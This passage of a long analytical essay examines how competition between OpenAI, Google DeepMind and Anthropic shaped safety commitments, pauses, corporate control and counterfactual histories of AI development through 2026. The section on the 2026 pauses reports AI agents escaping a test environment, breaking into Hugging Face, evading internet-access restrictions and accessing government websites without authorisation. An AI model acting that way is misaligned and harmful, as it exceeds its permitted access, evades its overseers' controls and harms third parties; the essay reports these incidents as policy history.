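Google took about three years after ChatGPT to overtake OpenAI. The recovery fits the view that Google always had the resources to lead in language models and that OpenAI mainly pushed it to use them. It also supports the founders in one respect, because for a time Google had to compete for first place instead of holding it by default. But OpenAI's emergency shows that Google also put pressure on OpenAI, which had entered the field to restrain Google and was now hurrying in response to it.

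The lead soon changed hands again. By August 2026 Google's best released model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI and several others on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Google's larger Gemini 3.5 Pro had repeatedly missed its release dates. That month Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman. One of the DeepMind engineers who spoke anonymously to Nolan described working 60-hour weeks "because it is a race". The same engineer thought Google had neglected coding while trying to protect its search business and beat OpenAI at chat. By then Anthropic had also overtaken Google, so Google would have had a strong reason to hurry even if OpenAI had closed.

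## Caution and control among several laboratories

OpenAI's critics predicted that competing laboratories would neglect safety, while its founders predicted that a rival would stop one company from controlling AGI. By late 2026 several companies had been training models of similar ability for about three years, long enough to compare both predictions with the companies' rules and what they did when caution put them at a disadvantage.

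### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI made its strongest promise against racing in the charter it published in April 2018. It wrote that it was worried about late-stage AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The terms would vary from case to case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

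OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help a rival would take effect late. A laboratory with a 50% chance of success over two years has a yearly chance of about 29%. If two laboratories have reached that point and work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 50%. In that year they would have to agree on what happens to OpenAI's staff, chips and investors. The promise also covers only a project that gets close to AGI before OpenAI does. If the two are level, OpenAI can keep racing without breaking its word, although Brockman most wanted to avoid a close finish. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival counts as value-aligned.

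OpenAI does not appear to have ever acted on the promise, though by September 2026 it had some reason to consider doing so. Its leaders were openly talking about the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, and Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, had models about as good as OpenAI's. But OpenAI could argue that it was ahead, since it had just released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

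OpenAI came closest to joining a competitor in November 2023, in the few days after its board dismissed Altman. The directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever, then a director, described these talks in a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit and said he had been unhappy with the idea. The directors were looking for new leadership because they had lost confidence in Altman, and there is no sign that they thought Anthropic was about to build AGI.

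OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in early 2023, still cited this promise, along with the cap on investors' returns, as evidence that the company's structure discouraged racing. OpenAI removed the cap in 2025. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, sets out the company's current principles and omits the promise. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but the company had not formally withdrawn the charter, which was still on its website in June with the promise intact.

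Altman's new principles contain a looser version of the charter's promise. He expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Unlike the charter's promise, this could apply when laboratories are evenly matched, but it doesn't commit anyone to stop competing.

### Safety rules that mention rivals

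Competition has improved some safety rules. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. OpenAI published a similar document three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Dario Amodei calls this effect a "Race to the Top". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives hiring as one example of how it works. Recruits often choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

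He is describing his own company's good influence, so some caution is in order. The British government was also pressing laboratories to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, which may explain part of the timing. Still, a single laboratory without rivals probably could not have produced this effect, which depends on recruits being able to work elsewhere.

Competition can also push the rules down. OpenAI revised its own rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in April 2025. Its announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, contained a new provision for the case in which another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements, on four conditions:

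- it has rigorously confirmed that the risks have changed;
- it says publicly that it is making an adjustment;
- it judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this provision. The third condition is the weak one, because it becomes easier to meet as the rest of the industry becomes more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival's unprotected model creates a 5% yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. A second unprotected model might raise this only to 5.5%, since most people who would misuse it already have the first. The second company can call that increase too small to matter, and so can a third. Each decision looks almost harmless, but together they remove any pressure on the first company to fix its model. The fourth condition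 prevents a company from lowering its safeguards to the rival's level, but they could still end up just above it. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any such adjustment.

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its safety policy took effect. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the new version dropped a pledge to stop training any model that reached a certain danger threshold unless the company could be certain the model would be safe. Jared Kaplan, who had led the work on scaling laws at OpenAI and was now Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes both Kaplan and the new policy, in which Anthropic argued that if one developer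 paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

In 2015 Scott Alexander had feared much the same thing, that the most careless developer would set the pace of AI development. He concluded that careful developers should stay ahead and keep their work secret, whereas Anthropic concluded that they have to keep up.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that Anthropic now presents some of its former commitments as recommendations for the whole industry, including a demanding standard for protecting its models from theft by state hackers. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in force. It also added regular reports on the overall risk from its models, and promised to match a competitor's precautions if they are more effective and cost about the same. This promise works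 in the opposite direction to OpenAI's provision, since a rival's better precautions can raise Anthropic's standards. The policy's appendix of commitments related to competitors was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Readers of the policy had easily got the impression that the commitments were more binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treated the change as a question of trust and asked how far Anthropic had broken its promises. He noted that Holden Karnofsky had advocated the new approach. Karnofsky, a former foundation director, had joined OpenAI's board in 2017 hoping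 to be a good influence on it.

This is the best documented support for the critics' premise that laboratories cut safety work in response to competitors. Anthropic, which its founders set up to be careful, gave up its most important safeguard, the pledge to pause, and one of its leaders named competition as the reason. The evidence is weaker on whether this made anything more dangerous, because Anthropic had never announced a pause under the old rule and nobody knows whether it would have kept the pledge.

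At about the same time, Anthropic refused to accept a contract with the Pentagon unless it explicitly ruled out using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose to strike without human oversight. Altman publicly supported that position. But hours after Anthropic turned the Pentagon down and the Trump administration said it was labelling the company a "supply-chain risk", OpenAI agreed to a deal covering classified military networks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026). Anthropic therefore lost a customer, but the Pentagon still had a supplier. Critics of OpenAI's deal started a campaign to persuade ChatGPT users to switch to Claude.

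### The pauses of 2026

Competition does not always stop a laboratory from slowing down while its rivals keep going. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work on its models. It had found that the forthcoming Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, and its AI agents had already escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) recounts that, days before the announcement, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. The pause did not delay Astra for long, as OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September.

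Several insiders thought this was far too little. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in early September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing "at maximum speed for much longer". Jacob Coxon left Anthropic to avoid contributing to what he saw as a race with OpenAI, and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger but thought the company was trying its best. Murgia's *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (2026) also traces a race towards ever more powerful models to the split between the two companies. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) goes further, suggesting that the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without the split.

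Altman told his staff that month that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its competitors, though agreement could be difficult, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. On 12 September Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for independent evaluators inside each company with the same access as employees, joint control of the pace of AI by democratic governments and industry, and an American effort to coordinate with China on safety. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised the same for OpenAI and accepted that the shift towards safety would involve trade-offs, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Musk and Hassabis also backed the essay.

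A few days later OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, again in response to its own failures. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* lists an agent that got round restrictions on its internet access to reach a public chatbot, and unauthorised access to government websites. Then the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord encourages steps like the embedded evaluators, but it is voluntary.

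Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. The company had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. After finishing any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using it for research into more capable models. No incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said he would extend it if he was not satisfied in January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

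Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues for scepticism about this announcement. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training begins. The company had already disclosed the delay to investors as a business risk on 26 October, in the documents for its stock market listing. It also released new versions of its products on 9 November. The writer still believed that something had moved, because a false statement in such documents carries legal risk. Delay may also hurt the companies less than they suggest. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

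The table shows which of these steps a company took alone.

| 2026 | Step | Did it depend on others? |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses some work on its newest models | No |
| September | Anthropic promises to admit embedded evaluators | No |
| September | Altman makes the same promise for OpenAI | It matched Anthropic's |
| September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | No |
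| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No |
| September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Yes, and nobody can enforce it |
| November | Anthropic delays its next model and adopts the 14-day rule | No |
| November | Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one | Yes, Congress has to act |
| November | OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people | Yes, other laboratories have to agree |

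So far, the companies have mostly slowed down alone. Their pauses were short or of unknown length, and each company decided when to end its own. A longer pause required a rival's agreement or a law. This fits a moderate version of the critics' argument, that competition limits how long a laboratory can pause but does not prevent it from pausing.

One company's pause may hardly slow the field. If the leader is three months ahead and stops for six weeks, the most advanced AI arrives six weeks later. If a rival is level, the company loses six weeks and the most advanced AI is barely delayed. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. All the American laboratories could therefore pause for several times as long as one of them could alone before somebody else caught up.

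Google did not visibly join in. Freedom Bunker's reposted article *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was holding back. The article is hostile to Anthropic, but release dates are easy to check. Hassabis had supported the September essay, but Google still pressed ahead when its competitors slowed down.

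The delay also looks small next to the speed of the field. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. At that rate, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make as much progress in the remaining ten and a half months of the year as it used to make in 21 months. Anthropic did not stop all work, so it probably lost less than six weeks of progress.

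In November OpenAI called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman gave the clearest explanation of why a laboratory wants rules for everyone, writing that without shared standards the more careful companies would be at a disadvantage. They proposed no way to enforce such standards. Their preferred measure was perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, and Pachocki admitted that it is hard to compare across laboratories.

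Governments have so far been reluctant to impose a slowdown. Trump has rejected the idea because it would let China pull ahead, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that the United States couldn't pause because "the Chinese won't pause". The race between the two countries would exist without OpenAI, though how intense it would be depends partly on how much OpenAI's products alarmed Beijing.

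### What happened to the nonprofit's control

The founders trusted a nonprofit to keep AGI out of the wrong hands. In 2019 OpenAI moved most of its work into a company that could take outside money. On paper, the founders' safeguard remained, since the nonprofit's board controlled the company and the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, with any further profit going to the nonprofit.

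The board tried to use its power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". One director, Helen Toner, had just co-written a paper that compared the release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude, and Altman had objected to it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 said they might accept. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

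Competition contributed to the board's defeat, because the staff could threaten to leave together only with a rich company ready to hire them all. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman had told Musk that a company close to AGI would matter far more than any individual in it, but in 2023 the people mattered more than the legal structure. The ability to leave can serve safety, since it allowed Anthropic's founders to go and Coxon to protest in public, but it also makes it hard for any board to hold back a laboratory whose staff want to go faster.

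In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would have given up control. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it, and quoted Altman's 2017 statement that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". OpenAI dropped that proposal in May 2025 after talks with the two attorneys general. Under the terms it settled on in October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the new public benefit corporation and can remove them. The foundation held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. On safety and security, the directors must consider the mission and not the shareholders' profits.

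The nonprofit thus kept its formal control but gave up most of its claim to the money. In a hypothetical case where the investors' caps totaled $1 trillion and OpenAI eventually earned $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old arrangement and about $2.6 trillion with a 26% stake. The difference matters if AGI proves as valuable as the founders expected and the nonprofit is supposed to share the gains with the world.

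Two other safeguards weakened. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, found that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from the statement when it restructured. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had long contained a clause that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. This clause was the main barrier to a large investor commercializing AGI. Willison (2026), a programmer who followed the clause's wording over the years, noted that it appeared to end on 27 April 2026.

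Musk's lawsuit could have produced a ruling on whether all this betrayed the founding mission, but in May 2026 an advisory jury found that he had filed his claims too late, and the judge adopted its finding two days later. Musk's lawyers said he meant to appeal. On 19 May they asked the court for a separate final judgment on these claims, which would have let him appeal before the rest of the case ended. By mid-August the court had not granted it and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq. He can still appeal when the whole case ends.

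The remaining claims are about competition. Musk and xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of shutting out rivals by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing competitors and through exclusive arrangements for technology and computing power. In June the judge doubted that these claims were viable, given the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for fuller arguments before deciding. In July she appointed a mediator, so the parties may settle without a ruling.

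### How many companies, and whose computers

Five American companies were training models at or near the frontier in late 2026. The table lists who has the final say in each and who supplies most of its computing power. The shareholdings are approximate and change with each round of investment.

| Laboratory | Who has the final say | Where its computing power comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes | Google's own data centres and chips |
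| OpenAI | Directors whom the OpenAI Foundation appoints; Microsoft is a large shareholder | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and others |
| Anthropic | Its board; before the company's listing, a trust could choose most of the directors; Amazon and Google are large investors | Amazon, Google and Microsoft |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Elon Musk | Mostly its own data centres |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes | Mostly its own data centres |

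Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind, and several publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough chips can run them. Far more people can now use a powerful model without Google's permission than in 2015, when Google owned both DeepMind and Brain. On this simple measure, OpenAI's founders got what they wanted, although OpenAI was not the only cause, since Facebook had its own AI laboratory two years before OpenAI existed.

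The five companies are less independent than they appear in the table. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their computing power, and both rent some of it from Google. If Google, Microsoft and Amazon refused to serve them, neither could train its next model on schedule. Google also profits when Anthropic does well. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, but the two laboratories that overtook it in 2026 were both its customers. All five companies also depend on a few chip designers, mainly Nvidia and Google, and on TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of nearly all the most advanced AI chips.

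Competition authorities usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and five companies with 20% each would score 5 × 20², or 2,000. Under the American merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated, so even five equal laboratories would meet that definition. Some laboratories are much larger than others, which would raise the score further.

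### Whether several laboratories check one another

OpenAI still makes a version of its founders' argument against concentrated control of AI. Altman and Brockman wrote in November that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", and they wanted an industry in which many companies can succeed instead of a race with one winner. When proposing a name for the laboratory in November 2015, Musk contrasted it with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Altman used the same image in 2026, writing that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer was to share the technology so that nobody holds the ring.

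There is some evidence that laboratories act as checks on one another. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that the two companies have negotiated a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models for dangerous behaviour, though the terms were not final. A rival has the skill to find faults and a motive to look for them that a laboratory lacks when it tests its own product. The Pentagon episode is more ambiguous. Because the government could turn to OpenAI, Anthropic could not decide by itself what the military may do with AI. A defender of OpenAI's founding can call that a check on a company's power, but Anthropic was trying to limit the power of the state, and competition removed that limit within hours. If Google had been the only supplier, both its refusal and its consent would have carried more weight.

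Critics reply that a few companies are still far too few. In *Our principles*, Altman warned against a future in which "a small handful of companies", which would include OpenAI, uses and controls superintelligence. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, argued in September that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could protect their lead, because they would set the standards for everyone else. Gomez has an interest as a competitor, but rules that only the richest companies can afford to follow would have the effect he fears.

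The steps that would make the race safer would also make the companies act more like one company. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* reports that the three companies had been discussing safety for several weeks by mid-September, and that the talks seemed to be about cooperating on safety, not a wider agreement to slow down. Amodei thought that coordinating the pace would need an exemption from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, thought the safety talks needed no exemption. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI, basing their complaint on the companies' public statements. Two senators proposed an exemption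 that would let companies share information about threats such as loss of control but would not cover a joint slowdown.

Laboratories can check one another only while none of them has a decisive lead. Leads have been short so far, but AI that speeds up AI research could lengthen them. A company three months ahead whose research runs twice as fast as its rival's gains another month of lead each month, measured at the rival's pace, and would be a year ahead after nine months. The lead wouldn't grow this way if the rival soon had equally good tools, as rivals mostly have since 2023. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would restrain such a leader and give people time to study each new model, so it would serve both safety and the founders' wish to prevent sole control. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that it would also give the officials who enforce it a kill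 switch over AI, and that Amodei had not explained who would check those officials.

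## The world without OpenAI: the alternatives each side assumes

Critics and defenders of OpenAI's founding make different assumptions about what would have happened without it. Critics tend to picture a careful DeepMind, far enough ahead to take its time. Defenders tend to picture Google pushing towards AGI for profit, even without a rival. People on both sides also say that another strong rival would have appeared within a few years anyway. The truth could be a mixture, with Google careful for some years and then hurrying. These assumptions lead to very different verdicts on OpenAI.

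### Hassabis's plan for a lead

The critics' picture has some basis in what Hassabis wanted. Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* reports a June 2025 account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He said the plan was for DeepMind to use Google's resources to build AGI first, then use its lead to improve the safeguards. In his account, Musk, Altman and Sutskever wrecked this plan by founding OpenAI because they didn't trust Hassabis with so much power. The article's introduction attributes to Kokotajlo the claim that Hassabis planned to be an "AGI dictator", but the body describes this only as the founders' fear. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI years after 2015 and cited the emails from Musk's lawsuit, so his account adds little to those emails on the founders' motives.

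Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis for his 2026 biography, is a better source on the plan itself. *Book review*, a LessWrong review of the biography, quotes him as writing that Hassabis thought a "singleton", meaning a single project with no competitors, offered the best chance of safe AI. Hassabis imagined an elite group of scientists working on superintelligence in a secluded research centre, something like the Manhattan Project. Mallaby says the idea came up in conversation "periodically", so it sounds more like a recurring hope than a worked-out plan.

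The reasoning is the same as in Ben Hoffman's criticism of OpenAI, that a laboratory with a long lead has time to stop for safety work. But DeepMind would also have to recognise in time that it was close to AGI, and Sutskever's plan to publish early and close later had the same weakness. DeepMind's plan also relied on Hassabis, or someone who agreed with him, being in charge when AGI was close. He stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, before AGI had arrived.

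The plan is also almost exactly what OpenAI's founders feared. The lack of competitors that lets one team be careful also means nobody can stop it from misusing AGI, so a critic who prefers this world to ours has to accept that risk.

Mallaby writes that for people who believed in the singleton, OpenAI's founding "represented the Fall". Hassabis also had a personal grievance. Musk and Reid Hoffman had attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, and in Mallaby's account they used what they heard there to "double-cross him". Musk didn't get the idea for a new laboratory at the meeting, since he had agreed on its outline with Altman in June 2015 and by most accounts the meeting took place that August. But he sat on DeepMind's safety board with a rival project already in mind, which is reason enough for Hassabis to be angry.

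### Whether Google would have let DeepMind slow down

Google owned DeepMind, so Hassabis could not have carried out his plan without its consent. DeepMind's leaders pressed Google to agree to an ethics and safety board, and Suleyman was the most eager of them, according to the LessWrong review. The board does not appear to have met again after the meeting at SpaceX. Critics can fairly say that OpenAI contributed to the board's failure, since two of the people at that meeting went on to back a competitor. But Google could have replaced them if it had wanted an outside board.

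DeepMind's leaders then spent three years trying to gain independence from Google, backed by a $1 billion pledge from Reid Hoffman. They wanted the kind of legal structure nonprofits use because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind's founders thus worried about Google's control for some of the same reasons as OpenAI's founders did. This is a problem for critics who assume DeepMind would have gone slowly, because its leaders didn't trust Google to let them.

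A smaller experiment ended the same way. DeepMind had set up an Independent Review Panel of outside experts to oversee its work with British hospitals. In 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the health team, and the panel ended. Mallaby's book covers the panel, OpenAI's nonprofit board, the British government's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, and Hassabis's hope for an international body like CERN to oversee the last steps to AGI. The Wire's review of the book counts all of them as failures.

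Google's management also had other priorities. The LessWrong reviewer describes significant tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who came across as "a bit myopic about the potential of AI". Page and Brin understood it better but weren't active enough in the company to offset Pichai's focus on the near term. A chief executive who doesn't expect AGI soon won't rush towards it, so Google might well have been slow for some years. But he also has little reason to use a lead to work on safety, and Google would probably have sped up once AI looked profitable. If Musk's story about Page is true, Page, Google's most powerful shareholder, thought it unfair to favour humans over machines, which gives little reason to think he would have insisted on a long pause just before AGI.

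There is better evidence that Google was patient. Semafor writes that DeepMind worked separately and autonomously within Google for years, until the AI race pushed it into a central role in Google's products. In 2019 Alphabet forgave DeepMind about £1.1 billion in loans and interest. Google kept its chatbot LaMDA from the public for almost two years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*, writes that Google risked being seen as a "sleeping giant" while its competitors raced ahead.

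This evidence shows that Google was patient about revenue and cautious about releasing products, but not that it slowed down research. DeepMind's spending grew quickly in its years of autonomy, and when it had a model better than GPT-3, it kept the model secret and went on working. There is no well-known case before 2022 in which Google or DeepMind stopped building a more capable system so that safety research could catch up. Without OpenAI, Google would probably have released AI to the public later, but the idea that it would have paused on the way to AGI rests mostly on hope about what Hassabis would have done.

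### Google alone and under commercial pressure

Google would have faced some commercial pressure even if nobody had founded OpenAI. Facebook competed with it for advertising, Amazon and Microsoft for cloud customers, and all three for researchers. Google began using BERT in its search engine in October 2019 for reasons unrelated to any threat from OpenAI. Hassabis was also a willing competitor. Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of him is that he is "so consumed with winning the race" that it distorts DeepMind's mission. After Google merged Brain and DeepMind, Hassabis organised researchers into "strike teams", a method he had brought from video game development. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026) partly credits this method for Gemini overtaking OpenAI on benchmarks.

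But commercial pressure pushes a company towards what it can sell, and a chatbot that gives direct answers threatened the advertisements Google sold next to its search results. Without a serious competitor, Google would probably have kept enlarging language models for search, translation and email, and shown the public very little of them. Based on the estimate from GPT-3 and its rivals, the models would have come a year or so later than they did, and the chatbots later still.

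Mallaby's account of ChatGPT fits this. OpenAI released it rather hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Without OpenAI there would have been no Anthropic and no such rumour. Mallaby concludes that once consumers had taken to ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". This supports the critics' claim that OpenAI shortened the time between building a model and releasing it. But it also means that much of any damage came from one hurried decision in 2022 rather than from the founding.

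Hassabis has defended commercial pressure, at least in his own case. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026), he calls the competition in AI "ferocious" but says that commercial pressures are "actually driving the right type of behavior". Business customers want reliable AI, so a purely commercial Google might have done some safety work to make sales. Hassabis was selling to such customers, though. But five months later, Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that he was worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and wanted "smart regulation".

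If Google had been the only leading laboratory in 2018, it might well have had serious competition by 2022 even without OpenAI. Researchers who want to release their work leave a company that won't let them, as Shazeer and De Freitas left Google in 2021. Any of the big technology companies could have hired such people, or investors could have backed them.

### The other laboratories of 2015

Large companies were already paying a great deal for AI before OpenAI existed. In December 2012 Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid against one another for a company consisting of the Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students. Google won with a bid of $44 million. One of the students was Sutskever, who left Google three years later to help start OpenAI.

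The contest for DeepMind was similar. Fortune and the LessWrong review both report that Facebook offered more money than Google. Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg didn't seem to see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. According to the review, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, and may have drawn Google's attention to it by boasting to Page about his investment. Peter Thiel, an early backer, had stopped investing in DeepMind by late 2012, partly because it had become too expensive.

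By the time of OpenAI's launch, at least three companies besides Google had strong research groups:

- Facebook had opened its AI laboratory in December 2013 under Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks.
- Baidu, the Chinese search company, had hired Andrew Ng from Google Brain's circle in 2014 and given him a laboratory in Silicon Valley. Dario Amodei worked there on speech recognition in 2014 and 2015.
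- Microsoft's researchers in Beijing won the field's main image recognition contest in December 2015 with a network of 152 layers. They published the design a day before OpenAI's launch.

These groups competed with Google for staff, prestige and products, but not obviously for AGI. In 2015 Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Zuckerberg's lack of interest had put Hassabis off. A rival that grew out of one of them would probably have adopted AGI as a goal later than OpenAI did, and with less concern for safety. Defenders can say that if somebody was going to challenge Google, it was better that the challengers worried about the danger. Critics can answer that a company with no interest in AGI doesn't race towards it, and that OpenAI helped make AGI a respectable goal for companies like Facebook.

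The Chinese state had its own reasons to take an interest in AI. In May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at Wuzhen, a year after beating Lee Sedol. Two months later China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Beijing would have had the same provocation without OpenAI, but it might have lacked a direction. When Huawei announced a Chinese language model with up to 200 billion parameters in April 2021, it was openly following OpenAI's GPT-3. Without that example, much of the Chinese money could have kept going to face recognition and other narrow uses for some years.

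Since then China has become a standard argument for inevitability. The Wire's reviewer thinks that the emergence of DeepSeek by 2025 had made the race "genuinely multipolar and therefore essentially ungovernable". The LessWrong reviewer is sceptical, arguing that nuclear non-proliferation treaties show that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now can still cooperate. He also reads Mallaby's evidence as showing that Altman and Musk started a race for reasons unrelated to China, and he suspects that China is mostly an excuse for a competition that people want anyway. He is right that China wasn't the reason in 2015, since it first appears in the founders' published letters in July 2017. That doesn't settle what would have happened later, because a government can enter a race that others began for bad reasons.

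### How soon someone else would have scaled language models

Historians of science have long noticed that several people often make the same discovery at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases, including calculus and the telephone, and argued that an invention becomes nearly inevitable once its ingredients exist. The list is biased because it would omit a discovery that nobody made for thirty years after it became possible. Still, the list makes it unwise to assume that only OpenAI could have done what it did.

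The ideas behind GPT-3 look like typical cases of several groups making the same discovery. In 2018 four groups showed, within ten months, that a network trained on a large amount of ordinary text could then learn particular language tasks much more easily. Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder published first, in January, followed by the Allen Institute for AI, OpenAI and Google. Joel Hestness and his colleagues at Baidu's Silicon Valley laboratory published the idea that models improve predictably with size in 2017. A group that included researchers at MIT published a similar method for predicting this improvement in 2019, a few months before OpenAI published its scaling laws. Amodei has said that he first noticed the pattern in speech recognition at Baidu, before he worked at OpenAI.

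Spending tens of millions of dollars on one model takes a decision as well as an idea. Baidu's researchers had the idea in 2017, but Baidu didn't build a GPT-3. In the first half of 2020, Google Brain, DeepMind, Microsoft, Facebook and Nvidia all had the chips and engineers to build one. Suppose each had a 15% chance per year of spending that much on one model without OpenAI's example, and that they decided independently. The chance that at least one would do it within a year is then 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%, and it passes 50% after about ten months. If each had only a 5% chance per year, it would take about two years and eight months to pass 50%.

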